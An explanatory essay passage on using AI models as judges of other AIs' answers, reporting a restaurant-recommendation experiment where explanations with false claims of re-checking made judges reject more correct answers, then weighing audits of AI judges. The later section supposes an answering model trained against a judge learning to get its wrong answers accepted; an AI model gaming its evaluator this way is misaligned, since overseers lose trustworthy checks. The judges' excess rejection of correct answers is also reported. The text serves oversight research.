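In many of the experiments with people, explanations made them accept more answers, but explanations make some AI judges accept fewer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. In one task, the user wanted a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The recommendation either met every requirement or broke one, and when it broke one, a review that exposed the error was always visible.

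The researchers showed some judges no account of the checks supposedly behind the recommendation, some a short summary, and others a step-by-step description. The most elaborate version also included the claim that one requirement had been checked again, which was false when the recommendation broke that requirement. The researchers wrote these accounts from templates rather than using real reasoning traces.

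| Judge | Right answers rejected, no account | Right answers rejected, most elaborate account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% |

The changes for the two Claude models could be due to chance. All five judges caught nearly every error with or without an account, so the false claims of checking did not fool them, and greater suspicion could only make them reject more right answers. Across the five, discrimination fell from about 0.60 with no account to 0.40 with a detailed one. If the AI giving the recommendations were right 95% of the time, these judges would catch nearly all 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations either way, but they would reject about 370 right answers without an account and 570 with a detailed one.

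The reviews in these tests did not name the restaurant they described, and judges gave this as their reason for about 60% of the wrongful rejections. Labelling the reviews with the restaurant's name helped, but Qwen still rejected 25% of right answers without an account and 65% with the most elaborate one. It seems to have assumed that the restaurant failed any requirement the reviews did not confirm. Its confidence did not help identify these errors, averaging 94% when it wrongly rejected an answer and 95% when it rightly accepted one.

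The experiment used only 19 tasks and included no hidden errors. It also had no human judges, so it cannot show whether people would have reacted differently to the same accounts.

### Who checks the AI judge

One argument for delegating to an AI judge is that researchers can test it easily. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports on more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges and 507 by people. A developer can give an AI judge thousands of answers known to be right or wrong, measure how often it rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones, and repeat the test after every update. Elasky and colleagues recommend such an audit before anyone relies on a critic, to find out whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The person then has to assess whether the tests were sound instead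 of assessing each answer.

An AI judge also has a low standard to beat, because many lay judges in these experiments would have done better by accepting every answer. Suppose tests show that an AI judge rejects 2% of right answers and catches 60% of wrong ones. By the rule for beating deference, following its verdicts is better than accepting every answer from any AI that is right less than about 97% of the time.

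The case against delegating to an AI judge is that those rates may not last. If developers train the answering model against this judge, and the model learns to get 97% of its wrong answers accepted, the 97% limit falls to 60%. A trick that works on an AI judge can work in every case it handles, whereas human raters' weaknesses vary from person to person. The judge may also make the same errors as the model it assesses, in which case its approval adds little evidence that an answer is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* therefore cautions against fully automated oversight where the stakes are high.

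Auditing an AI judge requires questions with known answers, and the positive results for AI critics come from code and puzzles, where a computer can supply the answers. If a second AI checks the judge, someone still has to decide whether to trust the second AI.

A sensible compromise is to ask the AI judge for something a person can test. If the judge finds that the school-trips app exposes medical records, it can give the app's maker a web address to open without logging in. If the pupils' details appear, she knows the judge is right without having to trust it. If the judge finds the app safe, she can't check that in the same way and has to rely on how often it has missed security holes before.
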